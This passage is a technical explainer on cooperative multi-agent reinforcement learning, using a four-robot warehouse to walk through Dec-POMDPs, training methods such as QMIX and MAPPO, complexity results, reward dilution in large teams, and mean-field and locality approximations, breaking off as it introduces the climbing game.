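# Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning at scale: why the coordination of many learners is hard to understand

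## What a team of learning agents is and how it is trained and scored

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to earn one shared reward. An agent is a learner that receives its own observations and chooses its own actions. It may control a robot, a traffic signal or a character in a video game. Researchers have applied the method to warehouses, road traffic and power systems, but they do most of the training in simulators, where a team can fail a few million times with little harm. Because the agents share a reward, they have no reason to compete. They still have to coordinate, though each knows only part of the situation, and the people who trained them may find it hard to work out whether and how they do it.

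The example throughout is a small warehouse with four robots, based on the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), a simulator that many studies in this field use. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes its rules. The smallest floor is a grid of 10 by 11 cells. A robot has four actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, and load or unload a shelf. An empty robot can drive underneath the shelves, but a loaded one has to keep to the corridors. A fixed number of shelves is on request at a time, by default one per robot. Each robot observes only the 3 × 3 square of cells around itself. Suppose that the team earns one point whenever any robot brings a requested shelf to the goal. All four robots then receive that point, including any that did not help with the delivery.

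### From one robot to four

Take a single robot first. At each time step it receives an observation and picks an action, and now and then a reward arrives. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses an action from what it has observed. The *return* is the total reward over one episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

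With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a delivery at step 50 adds about 0.6 to the return instead of 1. A *Q-value*, written $Q(h,a)$, is an estimate of the return that follows from taking action $a$ after the history $h$ of earlier actions and observations. Q-learning, the classic algorithm, starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every step:

$$Q(h,a) \leftarrow Q(h,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h',a') - Q(h,a)\,]$$

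The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, which is the reward just received plus the highest estimate for the next step. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference each update removes. Once the estimates are good, the robot takes the action with the highest Q-value. A second family of algorithms, policy gradient methods, adjusts the policy directly, making an action more probable when it has led to a better result than expected.

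The standard model for four robots is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it using nine elements, which are as follows for the warehouse.

- The set of agents $\mathbb{I}$, of size $n$: the four robots.
- The set of states $S$, with a probability distribution over starting states. A state is the full truth about the warehouse at one moment: where every robot and shelf stands, which way each robot faces, which shelves are on request.
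- The actions $A_i$ open to each agent $i$. One choice from every agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a} = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$.
- The transition function $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$, the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$.
- The reward function $R(s,\mathbf{a})$, one number for the whole team.
- The observations $O_i$ that agent $i$ can receive: the possible contents of its 3 × 3 square.
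- The observation function, the probability that the agents receive a particular set of observations after $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$.
- The horizon $\mathcal{H}$, the number of steps in an episode.
- The discount factor γ. (In practice, Amato notes, people tend to use either the horizon or the discount and not both.)

A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent. Robot $i$'s policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action given that robot's own history $h_i$. The best joint policy has the highest expected return from the start of the episode. Policies use histories because a robot's current 3 × 3 view does not show whether the aisle it left ten steps ago was blocked.

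Two features of this definition cause much of the difficulty in coordination. The policy $\pi_i$ doesn't take the other robots' observations as input, so each robot must act without knowing what the others have seen. The reward function maps a state and a joint action to a single number, which doesn't indicate which robot earned the reward.

*A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the difficulties that a team adds to ordinary reinforcement learning. Each robot sees only part of the warehouse. All the robots learn at the same time, so the warehouse keeps changing from robot 1's point of view, and an aisle that was safe to enter last week now has robot 2 in it. It is also hard to work out how much each agent's actions contributed to the shared reward, a problem called *credit assignment*. Finally,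 the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. Four robots with four actions each have 256 joint actions at every step, and ten such robots have 1,048,576.

### Ways of training the team

Controlling the four robots as one large robot with 256 actions would require fast, reliable communication between them and a central controller while they work, and the number of joint actions soon becomes unmanageable as the team grows. Most research therefore uses *centralised training with decentralised execution*, in which training uses information about the whole team but the resulting policies run on local observations alone. The learning program can use every robot's position in the simulator, but on the warehouse floor each robot has only its own 3 × 3 square and its memory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the dominant paradigm for cooperative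 teams and as a design principle that covers many algorithms. Amato knows of no formal definition, and counts any method that uses information or coordination in training that the agents lack afterwards.

**Independent learners.** Each robot can also learn as if it were alone. In independent Q-learning (IQL), robot $i$ keeps its own estimates $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ and applies the update above to them, with the team's reward in place of $r$. It treats the other robots as part of the environment. If robot 4 is turning left in a corner when robot 2 completes a delivery, the reward counts toward robot 4's estimate for turning left. Such coincidences should average out over many episodes, but this takes longer with more teammates. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) notes that IQL is not guaranteed to converge, even with unlimited exploration, because the other agents' policies keep changing.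 The paper also calls IQL a surprisingly strong baseline in practice.

Independent PPO (IPPO) does the same with proximal policy optimisation, a policy gradient method. Each robot has an *actor*, which is its policy, and a *critic*, which estimates the return to expect from the robot's current history. The difference between what happened and what the critic expected is the advantage $A_i$. Let ρ be the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Training then maximises

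$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

so that the policy gains nothing by moving an action's probability much further than a fraction ε in one round. The clipping keeps a lucky episode from rewriting the policy.

**A central critic.** Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) keeps the separate actors but gives them one critic with access to the whole team's information. The critic is used only during training. In a simple version, the advantage is $r + \gamma V(\mathbf{h}') - V(\mathbf{h})$, where $V$ is the critic's estimate and $\mathbf{h}$ the histories of all four robots together. Every robot gets the same advantage, so a central critic can make the estimate of the team's prospects steadier without identifying which robots improved them. According to Amato, MAPPO and IPPO usually score about the same on the standard benchmarks.

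Researchers often give a central critic only the true state as input. Amato regards this as a mistake whenever the agents have partial views. For example, the robots may stand in exactly the same places before and after they search an aisle for a requested shelf. This critic assigns both situations the same value, although the robots have more information in the second. A critic that takes the agents' histories as well as the state avoids this bias.

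**Value decomposition.** Another approach writes the team's Q-value as a function of one Q-value per agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) use the simplest function there is, a sum:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Training adjusts all the individual networks to bring the sum of their $Q_i$ values closer to the team's reward plus the discounted sum of their best values at the next step. After training, each robot takes the action with its own highest $Q_i$, so the robots don't need to communicate.

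Rashid and colleagues and Amato both warn that only the sum of the terms estimates a return. The individual terms do not, so $Q_3$ is not robot 3's share of the result. If we add 5 to every value of $Q_1$ and subtract 5 from every value of $Q_2$, the sum stays the same, as do the actions that the two robots choose, so both versions fit the training data equally well.

QMIX, the method that Rashid and colleagues introduced, replaces the sum with a neural network that mixes the individual values and may bend and weight them. It imposes one condition:

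$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

In words, raising one robot's value can never lower the team's value. QMIX enforces this by keeping the weights of the mixing network non-negative. A set of smaller networks generates those weights from the true state, so the mixture can differ from one situation to the next. If every robot picks the action with its own highest value, no other joint action can have a higher $Q_{tot}$, so ten robots with four actions each can find the best joint action by comparing 40 numbers instead of 1,048,576. However, QMIX cannot exactly represent a task in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment, as when two robots meet at a narrow aisle and each should go only if the other waits.

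Any of these methods can use **parameter sharing**, in which all agents use one set of network weights. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, describe the usual arrangement. The network receives an agent's observations and a string of zeros with a single one, whose position identifies the agent, and the training error is summed over all agents. What robot 2 learns about carrying a shelf round a corner is then available to the other three at once. The robots can still behave differently, since their histories and identifiers differ. Sharing is so common that it blurs the categories of method. Standard implementations of IPPO use it, so Amato declines to call them decentralised. Papoudakis and colleagues also note that a single network can become a bottleneck when the agents have different abilities.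 Anyone who wants to look inside the team has only one network to study, but no part of it is the policy of robot 3 alone.

### Test environments and scores

Six simulated tasks recur in the literature.

- In Level-Based Foraging (LBF), agents with different levels move about a grid and collect food. An item yields only when the levels of the agents that load it together reach the item's own level.
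- RWARE is the warehouse described above. Its rewards are sparse, because a robot must complete a long run of correct actions before the first point arrives.
- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) gives each agent one unit in a battle from the video game StarCraft II. The enemy side follows fixed rules, and an agent sees only what lies within a certain radius.
- The Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE) are simple movement tasks on a plane. In the one called Spread, $N$ agents must cover $N$ landmarks without bumping into each other.
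- Overcooked puts the agents in a cramped kitchen, where they fill a pot with up to three ingredients, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, stress that the agents have to divide the work on the fly and keep out of each other's way.
- Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, so each has to reason about what the others know.

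These teams are mostly small. No team in the 25 tasks that Papoudakis and colleagues set up had more than ten members, and the warehouse teams had two to four. Papadopoulos and colleagues later tried larger teams in LBF and Spread.

The score of a team is nearly always its return. Papoudakis and colleagues explain how they compute it, and their procedure is typical. They train each algorithm five times from different random starting points, or seeds. On the four environments they share with the list above (LBF, RWARE, SMAC and MPE), they test the team 41 times during training, for 100 episodes each time. The *maximum return* is the five-seed average at the test where that average is highest, so it is based on 500 episodes. The *average return* is taken over all 41 tests and therefore rewards fast learning as well as a good final team. To compensate algorithms that cannot reuse old experience,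 they give them ten times as many training steps.

This is a sensible way to rank algorithms. The maximum slightly overstates performance because it picks the best of 41 noisy tests, but it does so for every algorithm. It is less useful for learning anything about the team besides its rank.

### What it can mean to understand a team

"Understanding" covers at least four different achievements here, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

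One sense of understanding is *prediction*. Someone who understands the warehouse team in this sense can look at a floor plan and a list of requests and say which robot will fetch which shelf, or at least how many shelves will reach the goal in an hour. A computer with the trained networks and an accurate simulator can do this by running the episode, without any person having learned anything about the team. Prediction is harder, and more interesting, when the simulator is wrong or does not exist.

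*Explanation* means finding out why a team behaves as it does. Robot 2 stops at the entrance to an aisle whenever robot 3 approaches. It may be giving way, or its network may handle that stretch of floor badly and robot 3 just tends to be nearby. Both accounts fit what an observer has seen so far, but only the second fits if robot 2 still stops after someone removes robot 3. Explaining a team's behaviour therefore usually requires an intervention or a look at the inner workings of the policies, not just a recording of the robots at work.

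*Attribution* is the question of how much each member contributed to the result. One can count each robot's deliveries, or remove a robot and run the team again, but the two methods can give very different answers. If the others pick up robot 3's shelves once it is gone, the team delivers just as much without it, even though it carried a quarter of the load. A robot that never delivers anything may still help the others by keeping a corridor clear. To interpret an attribution, one needs to know what the team is being compared with, such as the same team without a robot or the same team with that robot acting at random. Credit assignment during training is a closely related problem, but a learning algorithm can use a rough answer if it makes the team better.

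The last sense is *knowing when the team will fail*. The robots have practised with these partners on this floor. Adding a fifth robot, blocking a corridor or swapping in a robot from another training run may leave the return unchanged or stop every robot on the floor. This sense probably matters most to anyone deploying a team. It does not require the other three in full, since an operator can learn from tests alone that the team jams with a fifth robot. But without some explanation, it is hard to know which tests to run.

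The return gives some evidence on each of these questions but not enough to answer any of them. Suppose two warehouse teams each deliver 20 shelves in an episode, at the same time steps. In one team, every robot delivers five. In the other, two robots deliver ten each and the other two sit idle. The reward function gives both teams the same return, and averaging over more episodes or seeds will not distinguish them. The difference matters to an operator, who could save the cost of two robots if the team is the second kind.

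That example shows only that a return can hide such things. Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023), who worked with LBF and RWARE, make the stronger claim that this is a real weakness in how the field evaluates its teams. In *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, they argue that relying on returns alone may obscure how the agents behave, and that this behaviour becomes harder to understand as the systems grow more complex.

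## What theory proves about deciding separately as teams grow

Ten robots with five actions each have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions, and every further robot multiplies that number by five.

The number of policies grows much faster, since a policy specifies an action for every history. Suppose each observation a robot makes is either "aisle clear" or "aisle blocked". In an episode of ten steps, it chooses its first action before observing anything, its second after one observation, and so on, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible histories. Assigning one of five actions to each history gives $5^{1023}$, or about $10^{715}$, possible policies. For two robots, the number of joint policies is the square of that.

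A problem can be easy to solve even when it has a huge number of possible solutions. A route planner finds the shortest way across a city without listing every route, because the shortest route to a destination contains the shortest route to each corner along the way. Whether teams have a similar shortcut is a question for complexity theory.

### Why a second agent changes the problem

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that deciding whether a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with expected return of at least a given target $K$ is NEXP-complete. This holds even for two agents, provided that the horizon is shorter than the number of states.

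NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of problems for which a machine that always guessed correctly could write down a solution and check it in exponential time. For a team, the solution is a joint policy, and even writing it out can take exponential time because it has an entry for every history. "Complete" means that the problem is in NEXP and is at least as hard as every other problem in it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for Dec-POMDPs would lead to one for every NEXP problem. No such algorithm exists, because some NEXP problems provably can't be solved in polynomial time, whatever the answer to P versus NP. Most theorists also believe, though nobody has proved, that NEXP is larger than EXP, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in exponential time. If they are right, the worst cases take longer than exponential time. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized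 Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives the running time in practice as up to double exponential, meaning an exponential whose exponent is itself exponential.

An algorithm can find the best policy for a single agent in polynomial time if the agent sees the full state. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough to solve it, but the known exact algorithms take exponential time. Adding a second agent raises the complexity to NEXP.

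The reason is easiest to see in the proof that Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman gave in their 2000 conference paper of the same title. The proof starts from a puzzle about filling a board of $n$ by $n$ cells with tiles. There is a set of tile types, with rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other, and a particular tile must go in the top left corner. Deciding whether the board can be filled is a known NEXP-complete problem, partly because the puzzle's description is so short. For example, the number 1,024 takes 11 binary digits to write but defines a board of more than a million cells.

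The proof turns the puzzle into a game for two agents. The environment picks two cells at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its cell. The team loses a point if the two cells are the same and the tiles differ, if the cells are adjacent and the tiles break a rule, or if the corner gets the wrong tile. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if the board has a valid tiling and both answer from the same one.

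If one controller sees both cells, the game is almost trivial, because the controller can name any two compatible tiles and name different ones next time. But when the agents decide separately, agent 1 doesn't know which cell agent 2 has seen, so its tile has to fit whatever agent 2 would name for each neighbouring cell. Those tiles have to fit their own neighbours in turn, so the constraint spreads across the whole board. Robot 1 faces a smaller version of this problem when it decides whether to enter an aisle. It doesn't know what robot 2 has seen, so it needs a choice that works well across everything robot 2 might have seen and might therefore do.

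In their 2002 paper, Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem stays just as hard when the two agents' observations together always determine the full state, so the difficulty doesn't depend on facts hidden from both agents. If the agents could pool what they see, they would face a single-agent problem solvable in polynomial time. The whole difference in difficulty comes from splitting the information between them.

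The theorem is little evidence about how difficulty grows with team size, because it gives the same complexity class for two agents as for any larger fixed number. It also concerns the hardest tasks that fit the definition, and many tasks are easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem drops to NP-complete if no agent affects another's movements or observations and the agents' combined observations determine the state. Sensors that each watch their own patch of ground might meet these conditions, but robots that can block one another's way do not. Giving the team a goal state to reach does not by itself lower the complexity.

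The theorem also concerns reaching an exact target. On the board of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, two agents that share a tiling with one bad join would lose a point about once in 1.1 trillion games. The team would miss the target, but no benchmark would detect it. The small loss is a feature of this game and does not prove that nearly optimal policies are easy to find in other problems. With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP exactly, but the method in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* gets within any chosen distance of the best return in finite time.

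Finally, a policy that is hard to find may be easy to describe once found. The theorem does mean, however, that nobody can compute the best possible return for most teams of realistic size, so nobody can tell how far below it a trained team falls.

### How a shared reward thins out

Learning has a problem of its own that does get worse with every added agent. Suppose that the team's reward is a sum of separate contributions,

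$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n,$$

where $r_j$ depends only on what agent $j$ does. The agents explore independently, so each contribution varies from trial to trial with variance $\sigma^2$. Agent $i$ wants to know which of two actions is better, and its own contribution is larger by Δ with the better one. It observes only $R$. The variances of independent quantities add up, so its $n-1$ teammates put noise of variance $(n-1)\sigma^2$ into every reward it receives.

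Let the agent try each action $m$ times and compare the two averages. The expected difference is Δ. Leaving aside any randomness in the agent's own contribution, the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(n-1)\sigma^2}{m}}.$$

For Δ to be twice as large as this noise, the agent needs

$$m = \frac{8(n-1)\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

trials of each action. The typical size of the noise grows only with the square root of the team, but averaging over $m$ trials shrinks it only by the square root of $m$, so the number of trials has to grow in proportion to $n$. Dividing the reward by the number of agents doesn't help, since that shrinks Δ as much as it shrinks the noise.

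In one simple game, every agent has one right action, worth 1, and one wrong action, worth 0, and starts by choosing at random. Here Δ is 1 and σ² is 1/4, so an agent needs $2(n-1)$ trials of each action. That is 6 trials in a team of four, 198 in a team of a hundred and 19,998 in a team of ten thousand. All the agents can learn from the same trials, so the total isn't multiplied by $n$ again.

The derivation depends on the robots' contributions being independent. If a blocked corridor slows every robot at once, their contributions rise and fall together, and both the variance of the sum and the number of trials needed grow roughly with $n^2$. Teammates that have stopped exploring add no noise in this game, so the dilution is worst early in training, when every agent is still exploring.

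Comparing averages is a crude way to learn, and a cleverer algorithm might need fewer trials. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it cannot save very much. Their proof uses the same right-or-wrong game, with the right actions drawn at random, and works by counting. The shared reward in one trial can take only $n+1$ values, so $m$ trials can produce at most $(n+1)^m$ different sequences of rewards. A learner that knows nothing else can end up with at most that many different policies. Any one of those policies has a chance of being nearly optimal that shrinks exponentially with $n$, because it would have to match almost all of the agents' randomly drawn right actions. For the learner to have a reasonable chance of success, the number of trials must be at least

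$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n + \ln(1/4)}{\ln(n+1)}.$$

The learner must determine $n$ yes-or-no facts, and each trial gives it one number between 0 and $n$. The bound is almost linear in $n$ and applies to every algorithm that learns from the shared reward alone.

Bagnell and Ng illustrate the result with a city of 100,000 traffic lights, where each trial lasts a day, and suggest that learning may take on the order of 100,000 days. That figure leaves out the formula's constant and logarithm. With both included, the guaranteed minimum is about 2,800 days, or between seven and eight years. That is still impractical for a city, though a good simulator could simulate that many days.

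Teams need far fewer trials if each agent can observe its own contribution. In the right-or-wrong game, one trial is enough for a team of any size, because an agent that earns 0 knows that its other action is the right one. For more general tasks, Bagnell and Ng proved that the number of trials need only grow with the logarithm of $n$. Each agent estimates how its own small neighbourhood behaves, and every trial provides data on all the neighbourhoods. A bigger team has more estimates that could be wrong, but the chance of a bad estimate falls exponentially with the number of trials, so a few more trials are enough for many more agents. The result assumes that the designers know who affects whom, that no neighbourhood is large, and that exploration reaches every local situation often enough. Finding the best policy from the estimates can still take a lot of computation.

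Bagnell and Ng also ran a test on a simulated ring of computers, where a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed and each agent decides when to reboot its machine. With the shared reward, the number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. With rewards from each agent's neighbourhood, it stayed about the same even with more than 100 agents. But they point out that learning from local rewards isn't guaranteed to find the best policy for the whole team. In the warehouse, rewarding each robot for its own deliveries would make learning faster but give a robot no reason to keep a corridor clear for the others.

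Policy gradient methods face the same noise. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, compared two ways of estimating the direction in which agent $i$ should change its policy. One uses the team's Q-value for the joint action that the agents actually took. The other uses a Q-value for agent $i$'s action alone, averaged over what its teammates might have done. They proved that

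$$\mathrm{Var}[g_{\text{joint}}] - \mathrm{Var}[g_{\text{own}}] \le (n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Here ε is the most that one agent's choice of action can move the expected return away from its average over that agent's possible actions, and $B_i$ limits how strongly agent $i$'s action probabilities respond to a change in its parameters. The bound allows the extra variance to grow linearly with the number of agents, but doesn't require it to. The right-or-wrong game reaches the bound when every agent still chooses at random and each policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of its two actions. The extra variance is then exactly $(n-1)/16$.

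The COMA algorithm remedies this with a counterfactual baseline. Before updating agent $i$, COMA subtracts the expected return given the teammates' actual actions, averaged over the actions agent $i$ might have taken. In the game, this cancels everything the teammates contributed, so each trial gives the exact gradient, however large the team is. Kuba and colleagues proved that, in general, $n$ drops out of the bound and only a term for the agent's own exploration remains. They also derived a better baseline for that remaining noise. In a small numerical example with three actions, it cut the variance from COMA's 1,015 to 673.

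This result is consistent with Bagnell and Ng's limit because Kuba and colleagues assume a critic whose Q-values are exact. The limit applies to any algorithm that learns only from the shared reward, including COMA, and a real critic has to learn its Q-values from that same diluted reward. A good baseline keeps teammates' noise out of each agent's policy updates, but the critic still has to learn how much each agent contributed, which takes at least as many trials as Bagnell and Ng's bound requires.

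### Replacing the other agents with an average

A large team becomes much easier to analyse if it doesn't matter which agent does what. *Mean-field* methods, which take their name from physics, assume that the agents are interchangeable. They have the same possible states and actions and follow the same rules, and each depends on the others only through how many of them are in each state or take each action. It is then enough to keep a headcount. With five actions per agent, the saving looks like this:

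| Agents | Joint actions | Possible headcounts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 625 | 70 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 |
| 100 | about $7.9 \times 10^{69}$ | 4,598,126 |

If the agents are interchangeable, learning from headcounts gives exactly the same Q-values as learning from the full list of who did what. The approximation comes from replacing the actual headcount with its expected value. Suppose each robot is carrying a shelf half the time, independently of the others. The fraction of loaded robots then varies around one half with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 25 percentage points for four robots, 5 for a hundred and half a point for ten thousand. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) gives the error of earlier mean-field methods as of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, the same rate. The approximation is therefore good for large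 teams but poor for the teams of two to ten agents used in most benchmarks.

Even with headcounts, learning can require a prohibitive number of samples. The number grows like $n^{|S||A|}$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions of one agent. This is polynomial in $n$, but the exponent is 1,760 for a warehouse robot that can stand in 110 cells, face four ways and take four actions.

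Anand and colleagues reduce the cost by sampling. Their model has one global agent, which can be thought of as a dispatcher, and $n$ local agents. During training, the algorithm picks $k$ local agents, ignores the rest and learns Q-values for this small team. When the full team runs, the dispatcher draws $k$ local agents at random at every step and acts as though they were the whole team. Each local agent does the same with $k-1$ others. With high probability, the return of the resulting policy falls short of the best possible by at most

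$$\frac{\tilde r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{n-k+1}{2nk}\,L} \;+\; \frac{4}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the largest reward in one step and $L$ is a logarithm that depends on $k$ and on the numbers of states and actions. The important feature is that the gap doesn't grow as the team does. As in an opinion poll, the accuracy depends mainly on how many members one asks and hardly at all on how many there are. Halving the gap takes about four times as large a sample. If $k$ grows with the logarithm of $n$, the running time grows only like a power of that logarithm, and the gap still shrinks towards zero, though very slowly.

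The formula is a much weaker guarantee for a particular team than it looks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no team's return can exceed 100, but in a very large team the bound stays above 100 until $k$ passes 200,000, even if each agent has only two states and two actions. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on γ may be loose, and in their simulations the policies improved steadily as $k$ increased. The theorem is safer to read as a statement about the rate of improvement than as a forecast of any team's return.

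The assumptions exclude some teams even when their agents are interchangeable. In this model, a local agent's next state depends only on its own state, its own action and the dispatcher's state, so two robots cannot get in each other's way. The reward is an average of individual rewards plus a term for the dispatcher. The learner computes it from the sampled agents alone, and so has information about individual agents that a single team reward would not provide. The model allows different kinds of agents if the designer includes each agent's type in its state, but this enlarges the state space.

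Other mean-field models do let agents affect one another, but usually through a plain average of the whole crowd. That average suits drivers who respond to the general level of traffic, but not a robot whose next move depends on the one robot in front of it. *GAT-MF* (2023) uses a weighted average instead, on the grounds that the strength of interactions differs between agents and changes over time. It improved greatly on earlier methods in tests with more than 3,000 agents, which suggests that the plain average discards useful information.

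Even where the average predicts the team's return well, it may not help much in understanding the team. If fifty of a hundred robots are carrying shelves at any moment, the same fifty may be doing all the carrying while the others stand idle, or all hundred may be taking turns. The number carrying is the same in both cases. A mean-field analysis can predict how many shelves arrive in an hour without showing that the team has divided itself into *roles*. It also cannot attribute the result to individual robots, because it treats them all as identical.

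A mean-field model hides rare failures in the same way. One broken robot among a thousand changes the headcount by 0.1 percentage points, while ordinary random variation in the example above is about 1.6 points. Ignoring the robot does no harm if it broke down in an open area, but if it is blocking the only doorway, the whole team stops. The model treats its influence as about one part in a thousand in both cases. Sampling can miss the failure too, because a dispatcher that looks at ten random robots out of a thousand at each step will include the broken one only about once in a hundred steps.

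The guarantee also weakens when the agents can share less information. Under the sampling scheme above, every local agent needs to know the states of $k-1$ others while the team runs. Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, drop this requirement. A local agent knows only its own state and the dispatcher's, and the dispatcher sees only $k$ local agents. Training alternates between improving the dispatcher's policy and the single policy that all the local agents share. They prove that this leads to an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies where changing either one alone would gain little, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{k}$.

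That guarantee is weaker than a guarantee of near-best return. Suppose the dispatcher sends robots to the north door and the robots have learned to wait there, although the south door would be faster for everyone. Changing either policy alone makes things worse, so the team keeps using the north door, even with more samples.

### Influence that fades with distance

In many large systems, unlike such crowds, each agent is affected mainly by those near it. Traffic at one junction depends heavily on the next junction and very little on one across the city. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) use this structure in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*. They place the agents on a fixed graph, where an agent's next state depends on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours. Each agent chooses its action based on its own state and earns its own reward,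 and the team's objective is the average of these rewards. Besides road traffic, their examples are epidemics, where infection spreads along contacts, and wireless networks, where two users interfere only if they share an access point.

Let $Q_i$ be the expected discounted sum of agent $i$'s own rewards, given the states and actions of everyone in the network. Now change whatever you like about the agents that are more than κ links away from agent $i$. Influence travels one link per time step, so the change cannot reach agent $i$ before step κ + 1. By then discounting has multiplied every reward by at most $\gamma^{\kappa+1}$. If no reward exceeds $\bar r$, the whole effect on $Q_i$ is at most

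$$\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}.$$

Qu and colleagues call this the exponential decay property. It justifies a *truncated* Q-value, which uses only the states and actions of agents within κ links and takes a weighted average over the rest. Its error, $|\hat Q_i - Q_i|$, is at most the expression above. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the whole network, so a city can add districts without raising it for any junction.

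The argument is useful mainly when the time horizon is short. For the error to fall below 1% of the largest possible value of $Q_i$, κ must be at least 43 links with a discount factor of 0.9 and 458 links with 0.99. A distance of 458 links is more than the width of most cities' street grids and far more than that of any warehouse in the benchmarks. The truncated table also needs an entry for every combination of states and actions within κ links. On a square street grid, there are 5 junctions within one link, 25 within three and 85 within six. With only two states and two actions per junction, 85 junctions give about $10^{51}$ combinations.

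Qu and colleagues give a tighter bound for systems in which the effect of the starting point fades quickly. If the difference between two starting points shrinks by a factor μ at each step, the decay rate improves from γ to γμ. With γ at 0.99 and μ at one half, the factor in the bound falls below 1% at six links instead of 458. Whether differences fade that fast in a real road network is an empirical question, and on a congested evening they probably do not. Without discounting, the basic argument fails. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) addresses that case, but proves the decay only for a certain class of systems and notes that the general problem remains intractable.

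Qu and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm, which uses truncated Q-values, approaches a point where small changes to the policies bring almost no improvement. This point may be only a local optimum. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds the gap between policies that use information from within κ links and the best centralised policy, again assuming that dependence fades with distance. The idea of using only nearby information remains in use, for instance in *Causality Meets Locality* (2025). *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines it with headcounts to model interchangeable agents spread over a network of states.

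Locality preserves much of the detail about individual agents that averaging removes, which helps anyone trying to understand a team. Each agent keeps its own policy and Q-value, so a junction that always lets the main road through can show up as different from its neighbours. An investigator can also use the bound to decide how far to look. When the decay is fast, anything that strongly affects a junction's future rewards lies within a few links of it.

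The warehouse breaks the assumptions in several ways. The theorem uses a fixed graph, but the robots' neighbours change as they move. The robots also all deliver to the same goal, and a shared goal, charging station or radio channel can link every agent directly to every other. In such a network, κ = 1 already covers the whole team, so truncation doesn't reduce the problem. Anand and colleagues make the same point about dense networks in general, which is partly why they use mean-field methods there. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) explains that the decay at rate γ holds when each agent acts on its own and its neighbours' states. A broadcast that makes all robots turn round at once would break this condition and carry influence across the floor in a single step. Finally, each agent in Qu and colleagues' algorithm observes its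 own reward. If the team earns a point only when a whole order is complete, agents have no separate rewards to observe, and the dilution that Bagnell and Ng analysed returns.

Truncation also hides problems that spread. Suppose a queue starts at one junction and backs up through twenty others, one per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss twenty steps in the future still counts for 82% of an immediate one, but a Q-value that covers only three links contains no information about the queue until it is three junctions away. Before that, the estimate reflects typical conditions in the rest of the city during training, which is accurate enough on most days but wrong when there is an unusual jam.

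## Small games in which learners with a shared reward fail to coordinate

Nobody can compute the best possible return for most trained teams, but in a game where two agents each choose one of three actions a single time, it is the largest number in a table of nine. If the agents still fail to reach it, the size of the problem does not explain the failure.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998) introduced the best-known of these games in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Agent 1 picks a row of a payoff table and agent 2 simultaneously picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

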